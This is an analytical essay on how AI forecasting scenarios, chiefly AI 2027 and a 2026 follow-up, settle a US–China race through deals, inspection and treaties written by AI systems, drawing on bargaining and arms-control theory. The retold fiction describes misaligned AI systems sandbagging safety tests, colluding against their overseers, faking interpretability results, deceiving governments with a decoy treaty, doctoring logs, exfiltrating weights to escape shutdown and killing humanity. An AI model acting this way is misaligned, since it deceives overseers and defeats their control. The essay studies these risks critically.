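# How AI takeover scenarios settle the US–China race: deals, inspection and treaties written by AI systems

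## Why rivals in an AI race find a deal hard to make

An AI scenario is a detailed story, with dates, of how AI development might go. Some are meant as forecasts, others as warnings or recommendations. Many describe a race between the United States and China to build AI systems that outdo people at most intellectual work. Several of these end the race with a settlement, which here means any arrangement in which the two countries stop racing or agree not to fight.

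A widely read example is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). A fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads the race. In mid-2026 its fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind, and China has roughly 12 per cent of the world's AI-relevant computing power. The authors worked forward from the present by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and threw out many drafts. They finished an ending in which the race continues, then wrote a second, more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises. They acknowledge that much of it is guesswork. Writing a scenario this way pushes its authors to decide who signs a settlement, who checks compliance and what each side gives up, but it can't show that the settlement would hold.

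The endings found in scenarios, and in the policy writing around them, fall into roughly six kinds:

- No deal. Both countries keep building until an accident, a war or an AI system outside anyone's control overtakes them.
- Victory by one side, which gets far enough ahead to dictate terms.
- A standoff, in which each country holds back because the other threatens to wreck its AI projects.
- A treaty between governments, which human officials negotiate and inspectors check.
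- A joint project, in which the rivals build advanced AI together.
- A treaty that the rivals' AI systems write, with humans approving the result. *AI 2027* contains two of these.

The difficulties with any of the negotiated endings are older than AI, and political scientists have worked out two of them in some detail.

### Promises that will not suit the stronger party later

Fighting is expensive and risky, so two rivals ought to be able to divide whatever they are disputing in a way that leaves both better off than a war would. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that such a bargain exists under broad conditions, and gave two reasons why states fail to reach it. The first is private information. Each state knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and has reason to bluff about them. The second is the commitment problem. Both states can see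 a bargain they would prefer to war, but at least one of them would have reason to break it, and no higher authority can enforce it.

Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to an open gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeated dealings usually reduce mistrust because a betrayed party can retaliate later, but a gunslinger who trusts wrongly is killed and can't. An AI race has the same problem to the extent that the winner could leave the loser permanently unable to retaliate.

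His treatment of preventive war comes closer still to the AI case. Suppose state A is rising and state B is declining, and in every period they divide a prize worth 1. A makes a demand, and B either accepts it or fights. A's chance of winning a war is p₁ today and p₂ from the next period on. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight both states put on the next period relative to this one, and c is what a war costs B. Once A has grown stronger it will demand as much as B will bear, and it has no way of binding itself now not to. The most it can do is let B have the whole prize today. B attacks at once if

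δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Suppose δ = 0.9, c = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.5, so that fighting now is worth 4.5 to B. If A's chance of winning will rise only to 0.55, peace is worth up to 4.6 to B, and B does not attack. If it will rise to 0.9, the best peace A can offer is worth 1.45, and B attacks even though neither state has misjudged the other. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears a later attack less than it fears "the peace it will have to accept".

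A leading country that expects its AI systems to speed up their own development can promise today to share the gains or to respect its rival's interests. The trailing country has to ask what would make the leader keep that promise once its lead has grown.

Fearon sees one way out: a rising state may avoid being attacked if it gives away or limits some of the sources of its new power. In an AI race, these might be chips or a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model and let whoever has them run it). But a transfer can create the same problem in reverse, because a country that hands over chips as part of a settlement is weaker in the next negotiation. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because the Finns did not trust Stalin to stop there.

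### Inspection that exposes the inspected party

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why states seldom agree to limit arms. A state that wants to prove it is not arming can let the other side inspect. With enough access, inspectors would detect cheating at once, so neither side would have to trust the other. A full explanation must therefore also cover why states refuse that access.

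They argue that inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. A visit that confirms a base has no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base. Any deal therefore has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must be good enough that cheating would probably be detected (the transparency requirement), but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring side would gain more from exploiting the information than from keeping the deal (the security requirement). One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, which they say obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use the findings to help overthrow the regime.

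In their formal model, the two requirements set a minimum and a maximum level of openness, and a deal that depends on inspection is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. The model also implies that if inspection revealed nothing of military use, the rivals could always make a deal, however much they stood to gain by cheating, and even if monitoring were imperfect.

Inspectors need more access to catch cheating when the restricted activity is small, quick, spread over many sites or hard to tell from civilian work. A state can safely allow them less access when other secrets sit in the same buildings. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material with a ban on turning freely produced material into bombs. The production ban is much easier to inspect because production needs large, slow and conspicuous plants, while bomb-making could go on quietly at many military bases.

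In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. The same systems serve civilian and military purposes, so an inspector who wanted to know what a model was for would probably need its algorithms, its training data and the plans for using it. That access could reveal much about the host's other military capabilities, whereas inspectors who visit a nuclear power station learn little about the host's tanks and aircraft.

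Brundage, in the same volume, is more hopeful. Training a leading model takes a very large, identifiable stock of chips from a concentrated supply chain, and special-purpose hardware might let inspectors confirm narrow facts about a computation without seeing the rest. He concedes that inspectors are unlikely to be able to tell civilian from military use by outward signs alone. Much of the disagreement is about what an inspector has to see. Vaynman and Volpe are probably right if inspectors need to read the code, but if it is enough to count chips and confirm a few facts about their use, AI is somewhat like the fissile-material case.

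Rivals do sometimes reach agreement. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that uncertainty from domestic upheaval, such as a change of leadership, can make this possible. States that had relied on informal understandings then hedge with lightly monitored agreements, while states that had expected deception take a calculated risk on intensively verified ones.

### When cheating pays

A short calculation gives the transparency requirement a number. Take one party to an agreement that limits AI development. Let V be the value to it of complying, G its gain from cheating undetected, L its loss if caught, and p the chance that the other side catches it in time. Cheating brings G with probability 1 − p and costs L with probability p, so the party cheats if

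(1 − p)G − pL > V

Solving for p gives the detection rate at which it is indifferent:

p* = (G − V)/(G + L)

With V = 10, G = 50 and L = 30 (the numbers are illustrative, in arbitrary units), p* is 40/80, or 0.5. A treaty between parties with these stakes needs better than an even chance of catching a covert project. Now hold V and L fixed and let the prize for winning grow:

| Gain from undetected cheating (G) | Detection rate needed (p*) | Chance of escape the treaty can tolerate |
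|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 200 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The required rate stays below 1, which fits the finding that monitoring need not be perfect. But it comes close to 1, and the last few percentage points are likely to be the hardest for inspectors to achieve, because they involve looking in the places the host least wants inspected.

Two other changes also lower the threshold. With G at 200, raising the value of compliance from 10 to 30, for instance by sharing the benefits of AI, lowers p* from 0.83 to 0.74. Raising the loss if caught from 30 to 200 instead lowers it to 0.48. Punishment has the larger effect in this example, but it works only while the other side can still punish. The definition of p therefore includes the words "in time", so discovering a covert project after it has produced a decisive advantage counts as missing it.

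Coe and Vaynman build the timing into their own condition. In their model the monitored state does not cheat if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλD − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret work succeeds, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects a round that has not yet succeeded. S is the surplus from the deal, which a cheater forfeits, D is how much better off the cheater would be if newly armed than if punished, k is the cost of the work, and δ is again the discount factor. Monitoring must be closer when arming is faster (a higher λ) or shifts the balance of power more (a higher D). They add that a limit of zero nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden bombs matter more when nobody else has any. By the same reasoning, a complete halt to AI development would be harder to police than a generous cap, because a covert project gains more on a rival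 that has stopped.

A lot depends on the size of the prize, G, which is disputed. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that advanced AI would cancel nuclear deterrence. He argues that a disarming first strike would require thousands of untestable steps to go right, and that even a perfect missile shield would not stop a smuggled bomb. A country that can destroy some of its rival's cities stays dangerous to invade, however capable the rival's AI is. If he is right, G is much smaller than the more dramatic scenarios assume, and moderate inspection might be enough. In another chapter, Mueller points out that leaders decide whether to attack based on what they believe about AI, even if they are wrong. The relevant G in the formula is therefore how large the people deciding whether to cheat believe the prize to be.

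### A standoff under threat of sabotage

The main alternative to a deal is deterrence, which is meant to work without promises. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of it called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each major power watches the other's AI projects. If one moves towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), the other derails the project, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattack, and as a last resort by bombing or missile strikes. Since both expect this, neither tries to build superintelligence. Fearon's declining state still has a motive for preventive attack, but here the prospect of that attack is supposed to keep the leader from pulling away.

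*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes such a regime as one of several possible outcomes, and possibly the default. The precedents it lists include the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of the German one during the Second World War. According to the paper, the regime is stable only if each side can see enough of what the other is doing and can sabotage it. The first condition brings back part of the inspection problem, with each side relying on spies and satellites instead of inspectors.

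*Superintelligence Strategy* denies advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities. It says it describes a dynamic that may soon exist anyway, much as analysts of mutual assured destruction described the nuclear balance without calling for nuclear war. If carefully maintained, it argues, this dynamic could both discourage dangerous projects and prevent escalation.

This seems a fair answer to the charge of advocacy, but it is a weaker answer to an objection in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) about the second condition, the ability to sabotage. If leading AI projects become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the only threat left is a missile strike, and a standoff that depends on missile strikes alone would be dangerously unstable. One remedy is to leave AI facilities vulnerable on purpose. Mueller notes that this would be hard to arrange in the United States, where the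 industry is large, has many redundant parts and belongs mostly to private firms. It would also conflict with ordinary security. Brundage wants both countries to protect their most capable models from theft, and many of the measures that keep thieves out of a data centre would also keep out saboteurs.

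## AI 2027: two treaties written by the rivals' AI systems

*AI 2027* was published on 3 April 2025. Its lead author is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whose team is called the AI Futures Project, and the blogger Scott Alexander turned the team's material into a story. Millions of people have read it, including US Vice President Vance, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In each of the two endings, the American and Chinese AI systems write a treaty, and both countries then replace those systems with a jointly designed one called Consensus-1. One treaty leads to human extinction, and the other to peace, great wealth and the overthrow of the Chinese government.

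The endings share a history up to October 2027. Each of OpenBrain's numbered models helps to build the next. In February China steals the weights of Agent-2. American cyberattacks follow, but they do DeepCent little damage because China has cut its main site off from outside networks. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research. Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers intended. OpenBrain trained it mostly to succeed at hard tasks and could check its honesty only in a narrow range of subjects. Agent-4 now plans to build a successor that will serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain.

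OpenBrain comes to suspect Agent-4 but has no proof. An older model, Agent-3, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some safety tasks, as if they had been doing it badly on purpose. Other tests also raise suspicions. A whistleblower gives an internal memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether OpenBrain should keep using the model while DeepCent is two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 in both endings, to carry on in the race ending and to slow down and investigate in the slowdown ending.

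### Offers that lead nowhere

Before either of these AI-brokered treaties, human officials have several chances to make a deal themselves, and they pass them all up.

In August 2027 AI systems speed up research 25-fold at OpenBrain but only tenfold at DeepCent. China has about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power, while American companies together have 70 per cent. China expects to lose the race, so its diplomats sound out the Americans about an arms control treaty, without result. Officials in Washington have considered a treaty. They know that large data centres are easy to detect and that nuclear agreements offer a starting point, but on the whole they would rather extend their lead. After the leak in October, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and China, India, Israel and Russia join the demand, but OpenBrain continues its work.

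In the race ending, China tries again for a deal in November, when DeepCent has slipped to three months behind. The General Secretary fears that advanced AI would let the United States bring down his government. He is also frightened because Chinese safety researchers have persuaded him that AI systems may be misaligned. He offers "unprecedented concessions" for a treaty to pause development, though Kokotajlo and colleagues do not list them. Most of the American public favours talks, but when OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", he nods and the race continues.

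The President refuses because he thinks victory would bring an obedient superintelligence, which he values more than the Chinese concessions. But by November OpenBrain is already running Agent-5, which Agent-4 designed for its own purposes, so winning the race would mean losing control of the AI. A pause would be worth more to the United States than any concession China could add to it. The General Secretary comes closer to seeing this because he has listened to the people who were worried about misalignment.

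In the slowdown ending, a deal looks more promising in December 2027. OpenBrain has shut down Agent-4 and gone back to a weaker model, Safer-1, which reasons in English that its overseers can read. OpenBrain loses its lead as a result, and the two countries now have AI systems of similar ability. But the President has also used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets him direct private industry, to close the AI projects of OpenBrain's five closest US competitors and have most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. Its share of the world total rises from 20 to 50 per cent, five times DeepCent's. AI systems now do all the AI research in both countries, so brilliant Chinese researchers can't make up for the missing chips, as they might once have done. China expects the Americans to pull ahead permanently. It wants a mutual slowdown and is considering war if it can't get one.

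Diplomats discuss five options: do nothing, fight, pause AI development, merge the two countries' research into one international project, or set up an international regulator. Both countries choose to do nothing, although they have already been working on the technology to enforce an agreement. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the main problem political. Neither government wants to be seen giving in, and neither believes the technology can guarantee the other's honesty, whatever its own engineers guess.

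That last doubt seems only partly political. A government that has never seen a verification system withstand a determined cheat has good reason to discount its engineers' guesses, and more goodwill would not change that. Washington then tightens its export controls and requires all chips to have tamper-resistant features, including location tracking. These features are hardware-enabled mechanisms, built into a chip or its housing to report or limit where the chip is or what it computes. So some of the equipment a treaty would need gets built without one, on American terms.

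That winter, China has the same motive for preventive war as Fearon's declining state. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite *Superintelligence Strategy* for the parallel with nuclear deterrence. But China does not attack. It hopes for a quick way to align its AI without slowing down, and wishful thinking leads it to adopt one that does not work. This is one of the less convincing steps in the story, since the later treaty is possible only because China gambled on a technical fix instead of going to war.

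Washington gets one more chance to compromise in February 2028, when Safer-3, by then an adviser to the President, lays out three strategies: do nothing, race for a crushing advantage, or make a deal that gives each country most of what it wants. The President chooses to race, reasoning that China may not fight and that, if it does, there will probably be time to make a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons.

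### The race ending

In this branch, the AI systems make a deal with each other more than a year before the governments do. By early 2028, Agent-5 advises most senior American officials and is well on its way to controlling OpenBrain's computers. Only DeepCent-2, the newest Chinese model, understands what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same if it could. DeepCent-2 is also misaligned. Its goals differ from Agent-5's, but the two agree to support each other's interests against the humans.

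Agent-5 then convinces the American military that China is using DeepCent's models to build drones, hypersonic missiles and the means for a nuclear first strike, and it promises weapons that can resist them. The Chinese AI systems make the same case in Beijing. American commanders overcome their discomfort about taking humans out of military decisions. Both countries create special economic zones, where AI systems plan production and ordinary regulations do not apply. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. Some of the capacity goes to weapons, but most goes to building more factories.

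By 2029 the arsenals include insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers before anyone notices them, and missiles that are harder to intercept than any before. After a long debate, with AI systems assisting on both sides, the governments agree to end the build-up and use AI peacefully for everyone's benefit. The AI systems propose the central term, that both of them be replaced by a successor, Consensus-1, which will want America, China and the rest of the world to flourish. Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart jointly design Consensus-1 and the hardware it will run on. Under international monitoring, the United States ceremonially replaces the chips that run Agent-5, and China follows a similar procedure.

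This treaty would look very good to a government that trusted its own AI. The rivals jointly build Consensus-1, an AI that carries out and enforces their agreement. Each country gives up its national AI only as the other does, and monitors can confirm the exchange. Neither keeps a system that might one day be strong enough to break the bargain, so the commitment problem seems to disappear.

The monitors can't confirm Consensus-1's goals. The two AI systems that design it have been allied against the humans since early 2028, and they build it to serve a compromise between their own goals. AI 2027 therefore calls the deal a sham, though also a real compromise between the two systems. American experts would have struggled to discover this even if they had looked, because Agent-5 designed much of OpenBrain's monitoring. One example is a tool for reading a model's internal workings, which gives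 correct results in every test case and then falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless.

The treaty also removes the last possible check on either system, a rival. Consensus-1 waits to attack because it wants certainty and each delay lets it gather more power. It cures diseases, ends poverty and expands its factories until the only land left is where people live. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons and kills almost everyone.

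The AI systems were largely responsible for the arms race that frightened the governments into the treaty. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not claim that Agent-5 stoked the race in order to settle it later, and the build-up benefited the systems more directly by giving them robots and factories. But because of the race, the public saw the treaty as a rescue and was unlikely to ask who had drafted it.

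### The slowdown ending

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicated. It brings in several dozen outside researchers, who put the same questions to isolated earlier copies. Because the copies can't coordinate their answers, they contradict one another, and this evidence convinces OpenBrain's leaders to shut the model down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but people can read its plans. The researchers use it to develop Safer-2, which is both readable and aligned, and each model then helps to build and check the next. In April 2028, Safer-4 is far more capable than any human in every field.

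At a summit in June, some of the American delegates wear earpieces through which Safer-4 advises them, and the Chinese have laptops connected to DeepCent-2. Human officials observe the formalities while the AI systems steer both sides. Safer-4 strongly suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be aligned. The Americans tell the Chinese so, and the dispute that follows takes three steps:

1. The Americans say that they can prove it if China hands over DeepCent-2's weights. China suspects a trick and refuses.
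2. The Americans offer a set of tests, designed by Safer-4, that China can run in its own data centres. The Chinese have older models build and run them, and the tests report that DeepCent-2 is aligned.
3. The Americans ask whether DeepCent-2 could have sabotaged the tests, and how long it has been in charge of security at those data centres. The conversation gets nowhere after that.

Neither kind of test could have satisfied both countries. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, handing over the weights fails the security requirement, because the Americans could study the model for weaknesses. Tests in Chinese data centres meet that requirement but fail on transparency, because the model under suspicion guards the data centres. In a note, Kokotajlo and colleagues consider whether the White House might swear to its account under an AI lie detector. China would not trust a detector built by American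 AI systems, and its own systems might rig a Chinese one to make the Americans look like liars.

OpenBrain exposed Agent-4 even though Agent-4 had also been running its owner's computer security. But OpenBrain acted early, when Agent-4 was only somewhat superhuman. It cut the copies off from one another before questioning them and brought in people with no stake in the answer. China would have had to do the same to DeepCent-2 at the height of an arms race, on its rival's word. This suggests that the two countries would need to agree on how to test each other's AI systems before either depends on one, which they don't do in the scenario.

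In July DeepCent-2 makes Safer-4 an offer without the Chinese government's knowledge. The offer has to be deniable, so DeepCent-2 perhaps plants hints in its public writing that only another superintelligence would notice. It admits that it is completely misaligned, that it wants to accumulate power, computers and certain kinds of information, and that it does not care about China. It asks what Safer-4 will give in return for a deal. Safer-4 replies that its alignment succeeded and that it works for its American overseers.

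The two AIs settle quickly. Safer-4 and the United States are stronger, so Safer-4 gets the rights to most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. They set the exact shares by something closer to a game-theoretic calculation than to haggling. DeepCent-2 hardly cares what happens on Earth and leaves it to Safer-4. If Safer-4 wants to replace the Chinese government with an American puppet state, DeepCent-2 will agree in exchange for another few per cent of the resources in space.

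Neither system trusts the other, so they need a way to enforce their secret treaty, and they need to install it in full view of two governments. They write a decoy treaty that, on paper, gives the United States and China nearly everything they want, and its enforcement mechanism also enforces the secret treaty. The mechanism is again Consensus-1. Here its overriding purpose is to uphold the treaty, even against later orders or attempts to retrain it. The two systems also design chips that can run only Consensus-1, and both countries will exchange their old chips for these under standard international monitoring.

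DeepCent-2 takes the decoy story back to Beijing, while Safer-4 gives the White House an accurate report of the whole conversation. Both governments accept the deal. By August factories are converting to the new chips, which are tamper-evident, meaning that inspectors can detect interference. The two countries replace their old chips at the same pace over several months, so that neither gains by backing out halfway. American voters, who have been angry about AI for most of the year, are delighted, and the Vice President wins the November election.

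### Why most of the chips might be enough

According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, monitors do not have to find every chip. Once a supermajority of the chips in both countries run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to defeat the treaty-abiding machines on its own territory, which they compare to winning a civil war before starting a foreign one. A secret data centre would also be unlikely to succeed, because the country's own infrastructure would be used to search for it.

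This would be a large change from ordinary arms control, where inspectors have to find what the host wants to hide and the host's own institutions help to hide it. The calculation of p*, the detection rate at which cheating stops paying, gives a sense of how much it could matter. With the gain from cheating, G, at 200, that rate was 83 per cent. Suppose that a hidden cluster can no longer win the whole prize, because the monitored machines vastly outnumber it, and G falls to 50. Suppose also that a cheat now faces its own infrastructure as well as its rival's, and the loss if caught, L, rises from 30 to 200. With the value of complying still at 10,

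p* = (50 − 10)/(50 + 200) = 0.16

and fairly casual inspection would do.

The argument needs three things to be true. Most of each country's real power, including its weapons and factories, has to run on the replaced chips, or a general with older missiles could ignore Consensus-1. A small hidden project must not be able to overtake a large open one through better algorithms. Designers must be able to make a chip that runs one AI system and no other, even when a state with its own chip industry tries to break it. AI 2027 assumes all three, which is fair within the story because it has robot armies and superintelligent chip designers by this point. Real governments could not rely on any of them yet.

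The biggest assumption is about which treaty Consensus-1 enforces. Chinese inspectors can and will confirm that American data centres run the agreed AI system on the agreed chips, but the system will still be enforcing a treaty that nobody in Beijing has read. A fraud in the terms would be very hard to undo, because enforcement this strong makes the terms very hard to break.

### What each government knows

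Side by side, the two treaties look like this:

| | Race ending (2029) | Slowdown ending (2028) |
|---|---|---|
| American AI | Agent-5, misaligned | Safer-4, aligned |
| Chinese AI | DeepCent's model, misaligned | DeepCent-2, misaligned |
| Public terms | End the arms build-up, use AI peacefully, replace both AI systems with Consensus-1 | Make peace, replace both countries' chips and AI systems, let Consensus-1 enforce the treaty |
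| Private terms | Consensus-1 serves the goals of both AI systems | The AI systems divide space between them, and Safer-4 decides what happens on Earth |
| What Washington knows | The public terms | Both sets of terms |
| What Beijing knows | The public terms | The public terms |
| Result by about 2030 | Human extinction | A coup in China and a world government under American control |

An observer who saw only the public terms and the monitors' reports could hardly tell the two treaties apart. In both, the AI systems design their successor, monitors watch the replacement actually happen, and crowds cheer or at least markets rise. The difference is that one of the four negotiating systems is honest with the people it works for.

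The two endings differ less for Beijing. In both, its own AI deceives it, and it signs a treaty without knowing the treaty's real purpose. In the slowdown ending, China is defeated rather than wiped out. Pro-democracy protests break out there around 2030, the government's AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them, and a bloodless coup, assisted by drones, leads to elections. The superintelligences in both countries had planned this for years. Many readers will prefer that outcome to the survival of the Communist Party, but as a settlement between rivals it is a swindle, and the White House knew enough when it signed to foresee it. A Chinese official who read *AI 2027* would probably conclude that China should never sign a treaty drafted by AI systems.

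It is also unclear how Washington could tell which of the two endings it was in. When Safer-4 arrives, researchers disagree about whether it is aligned. AI systems wrote most of the tests and most of the argument for its safety, and the researchers know they will not get a second attempt. They have better grounds for trust than their counterparts in the race ending, because people could read the reasoning of the earliest Safer models and each model since has checked the next. The good ending depends on that chain, and Kokotajlo and colleagues say the ending makes optimistic assumptions about it.

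Safer-4 is honest, but it obeys a committee of perhaps ten to twenty executives and officials, including the President. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the scenario's two outcomes as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. That is slightly harsher than the original. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues say the committee could plausibly hand its control of the AI systems to Congress and eventually the public, or keep it for good.

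### Would Agent-5 need DeepCent's consent?

Both endings require two AI systems with different goals to reach an agreement and keep it. In a response to the scenario, Gatlen finds this implausible in the race ending, where Agent-5 is far stronger than its Chinese counterpart. Gatlen questions how the two could carry out a deal more than whether they would gain from one.

DeepCent's AI, the weaker system, would have trouble checking the design of a joint successor. Gatlen compares this to the lemons problem in economics, in which a buyer who can't tell a good used car from a bad one will pay only the price of a bad one. DeepCent's AI would have to demand large concessions to cover the risk of being tricked, perhaps more than Agent-5 would accept. Combining the two systems' goals might be harder still, because a model's values are spread through its whole architecture and nobody knows how to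 move them into another model. Gatlen's intuitive estimate is a 90.1 per cent chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract and transplant its own values accurately. During that time, human overseers might grow suspicious, or someone might build a more capable model.

As an alternative, Gatlen suggests a kind of Russian roulette. Suppose that open conflict had a 50 per cent chance of destroying both systems, a 40 per cent chance of leaving Agent-5 in control and a 10 per cent chance of leaving DeepCent's AI in control. The two could instead agree to a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of deleting DeepCent's AI and a 20 per cent chance of deleting Agent-5. This would double each system's chance of winning and keep the ratio between them at four to one. But each would still have to verify that the loser had been deleted, and no third party is strong enough to enforce the result.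 Gatlen accepts that this problem may defeat the lottery as well.

The scenario has answers to much of this, and the easiest concern time and suspicion. The governments want the treaty and sponsor the design of Consensus-1, so the two AI systems can do most of the work openly. The systems also have a lot of time by their own standards. They reach their private understanding in early 2028 and the treaty follows in 2029. In the first half of 2028 alone, Agent-5's copies do about a century of thinking.

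In the slowdown ending, Consensus-1 only has to enforce a list of terms, such as who owns which part of space, so building it is a more modest task than combining different parties' values. The objection about combining values has more force in the race ending, where Consensus-1 inherits the values of both its parents. Even so, Agent-5 is an unusually easy case, because Agent-4 built it around a single goal and rewrote much of it as readable, if very long, computer code. Nothing in the story indicates that DeepCent's model is as simple or readable.

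AI 2027 also explains why a much stronger system would bargain with a weaker one. Agent-5 cares far more about reliability than speed, because a delay of a few years would lose it only a tiny fraction of the space it hopes to settle, while a failed gamble could lose it everything. A weak rival can also still do a lot of damage. Gatlen points out that DeepCent's AI might get China to threaten American laboratories or bomb data centres, or might persuade the world to shut both systems down. A system in Agent-5's position could make large concessions to prevent this.

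AI 2027 doesn't explain how, in the race ending, DeepCent-2 would notice a trap laid by the stronger Agent-5 when the two design Consensus-1 together. DeepCent-2 is only mildly superhuman in early 2028, and by the middle of that year Agent-5 is far beyond any human genius in every field. The slowdown ending is more believable on this point because the gap is narrower. In February 2028, Safer-3 speeds up American research 200-fold and DeepCent-1 speeds up Chinese research 150-fold.

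If Agent-5 cheated its partner, people would be no better off, because Consensus-1 would serve one misaligned system instead of two. People would benefit only if DeepCent's AI saw the danger, refused the deal and exposed Agent-5, or if the two systems fought early enough for someone to notice. So if the objection is right, it makes the treaty less likely but doesn't make people much safer.

Gatlen also asks why a Chinese company stays close to OpenBrain when the other American companies drop out of the story. If there were several strong AI systems, two of them could not settle everything between themselves. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* starts with such a race, among three American companies and DeepCent.

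### A forecast its authors do not endorse

Kokotajlo and colleagues say that *AI 2027* aims for predictive accuracy and is "not a recommendation or exhortation". The race ending seemed most plausible to them, and the slowdown ending is their guess at what would most likely leave humans in control. They prefer the vote to slow down over the vote to carry on, but they reject many of the later choices in both branches and describe the hopeful slowdown branch as muddling through with a good deal of luck.

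AI 2027 acknowledges that little evidence supports its later chapters. For 2025 and 2026, the team could extend existing trends in computing power and test results. For 2027, it thinks events could plausibly move up to five times faster or slower than in the story. It compares forecasting the period after AI systems surpass people in most fields to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. Both treaties fall in that last period. In the introduction that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kokotajlo calls the team "highly uncertain" and hopes only that the story will resemble reality in some ways.

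The failed talks of 2027 are better evidence than the treaties because they involve human officials with familiar motives. A leader who thinks he is winning turns down a pause, and two governments that might both prefer one don't trust the ways of checking it. Consensus-1 is much more speculative. It shows that a treaty could pass every inspection and still work against the interests of the people who signed it, but it gives little idea of how likely that is.

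The team would prefer a quite different outcome. In July 2026 it called for an international deal among the major powers, with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Development that would take about a year in a race would then take many years, perhaps a decade.

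## A 2026 scenario in which several AI systems share power by treaty

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, gives OpenBrain no serious American rival, and in its slowdown ending Agent-4 lets the company switch it off. Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, published by the AI Futures Project on 11 January 2026, changes both assumptions. Two other American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, enter 2027 only a month behind OpenBrain, and Agent-4 escapes. Veld also assumes that alignment is slightly easier, the US government reacts more competently and AI systems are better at manipulating people. He kept the original dates to limit the changes, although 2027 is not the team's median forecast for superhuman AI.

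### How Agent-4 gets away

As in AI 2027, China steals the weights of Agent-2, and DeepCent uses them to make its own model, Deep-1. OpenBrain and NeuroMorph let their newer models reason in a dense internal code instead of English, which makes the models more capable and harder to monitor. Then NeuroMorph's Neuro-2 removes a safety check from hospital software to make it run faster, and four intensive-care patients die. NeuroMorph puts more of its computing power into safety research. Elaris, which had kept its model's reasoning readable, uses the results to build Elara-3. The new model also reasons in the internal code, but it turns out to be aligned.

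By September Agent-4 has long-term goals of its own and expects OpenBrain to find out. It does much of OpenBrain's cybersecurity work and uses that position to let the next Chinese theft succeed. Copying itself out directly would have left it with little computing power and no powerful ally. DeepCent tells Deep-1 to study the stolen model. Deep-1, which is also misaligned, evades its monitors and agrees to work with Agent-4. Each would like to cooperate only until it could seize power alone, so they spread hundreds of thousands of copies of both systems through DeepCent's operations to make each dependent on the other. Veld compares this to a corporate merger.

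In the comments on the AI Futures Project's blog, a reader asked why the more capable Agent-4 would not take over the merged organisation. Veld replied that people at DeepCent still decided which models ran on their servers and trusted Deep-1 more than an imported American model. He conceded that a slower merger would have been more rational for Deep-1.

In October a whistleblower reveals OpenBrain's suspicions about Agent-4, and Elaris absorbs NeuroMorph. The President orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other under the Department of Energy's supervision. They run hundreds of tests in a week, including some that no human team could have designed. Elara-3 grows more confident that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has doctored its own records and points out whatever looks suspicious in Elara-3, so the human scientists find the results ambiguous. The White House decides that Agent-4 is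 more likely than not to be misaligned and orders OpenBrain to shut it down.

The US government could force both companies to hand over their models' memories and logs. Nobody could have forced the Chinese government to do the same, and attempts to settle the dispute over DeepCent-2 in AI 2027 failed for that reason. Even with full access, the officials can't be certain and have to act on a probability.

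DeepCent also freezes its copies of Agent-4 because it fears sabotage. By then Agent-4 has sent its weights to cryptocurrency farms and regional cloud providers around the world.

### Which parties reach the table

In November Agent-4 publishes its weights on every platform it can reach and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, telling them that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. Washington threatens sanctions against any country that runs Agent-4. It also offers a share of American computing power to countries that let its auditors search their large data centres for the model. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India, Brazil and Iran, refuse and start using Agent-4. Meanwhile the President has forced OpenBrain to sell most of its computing power to Elaris.

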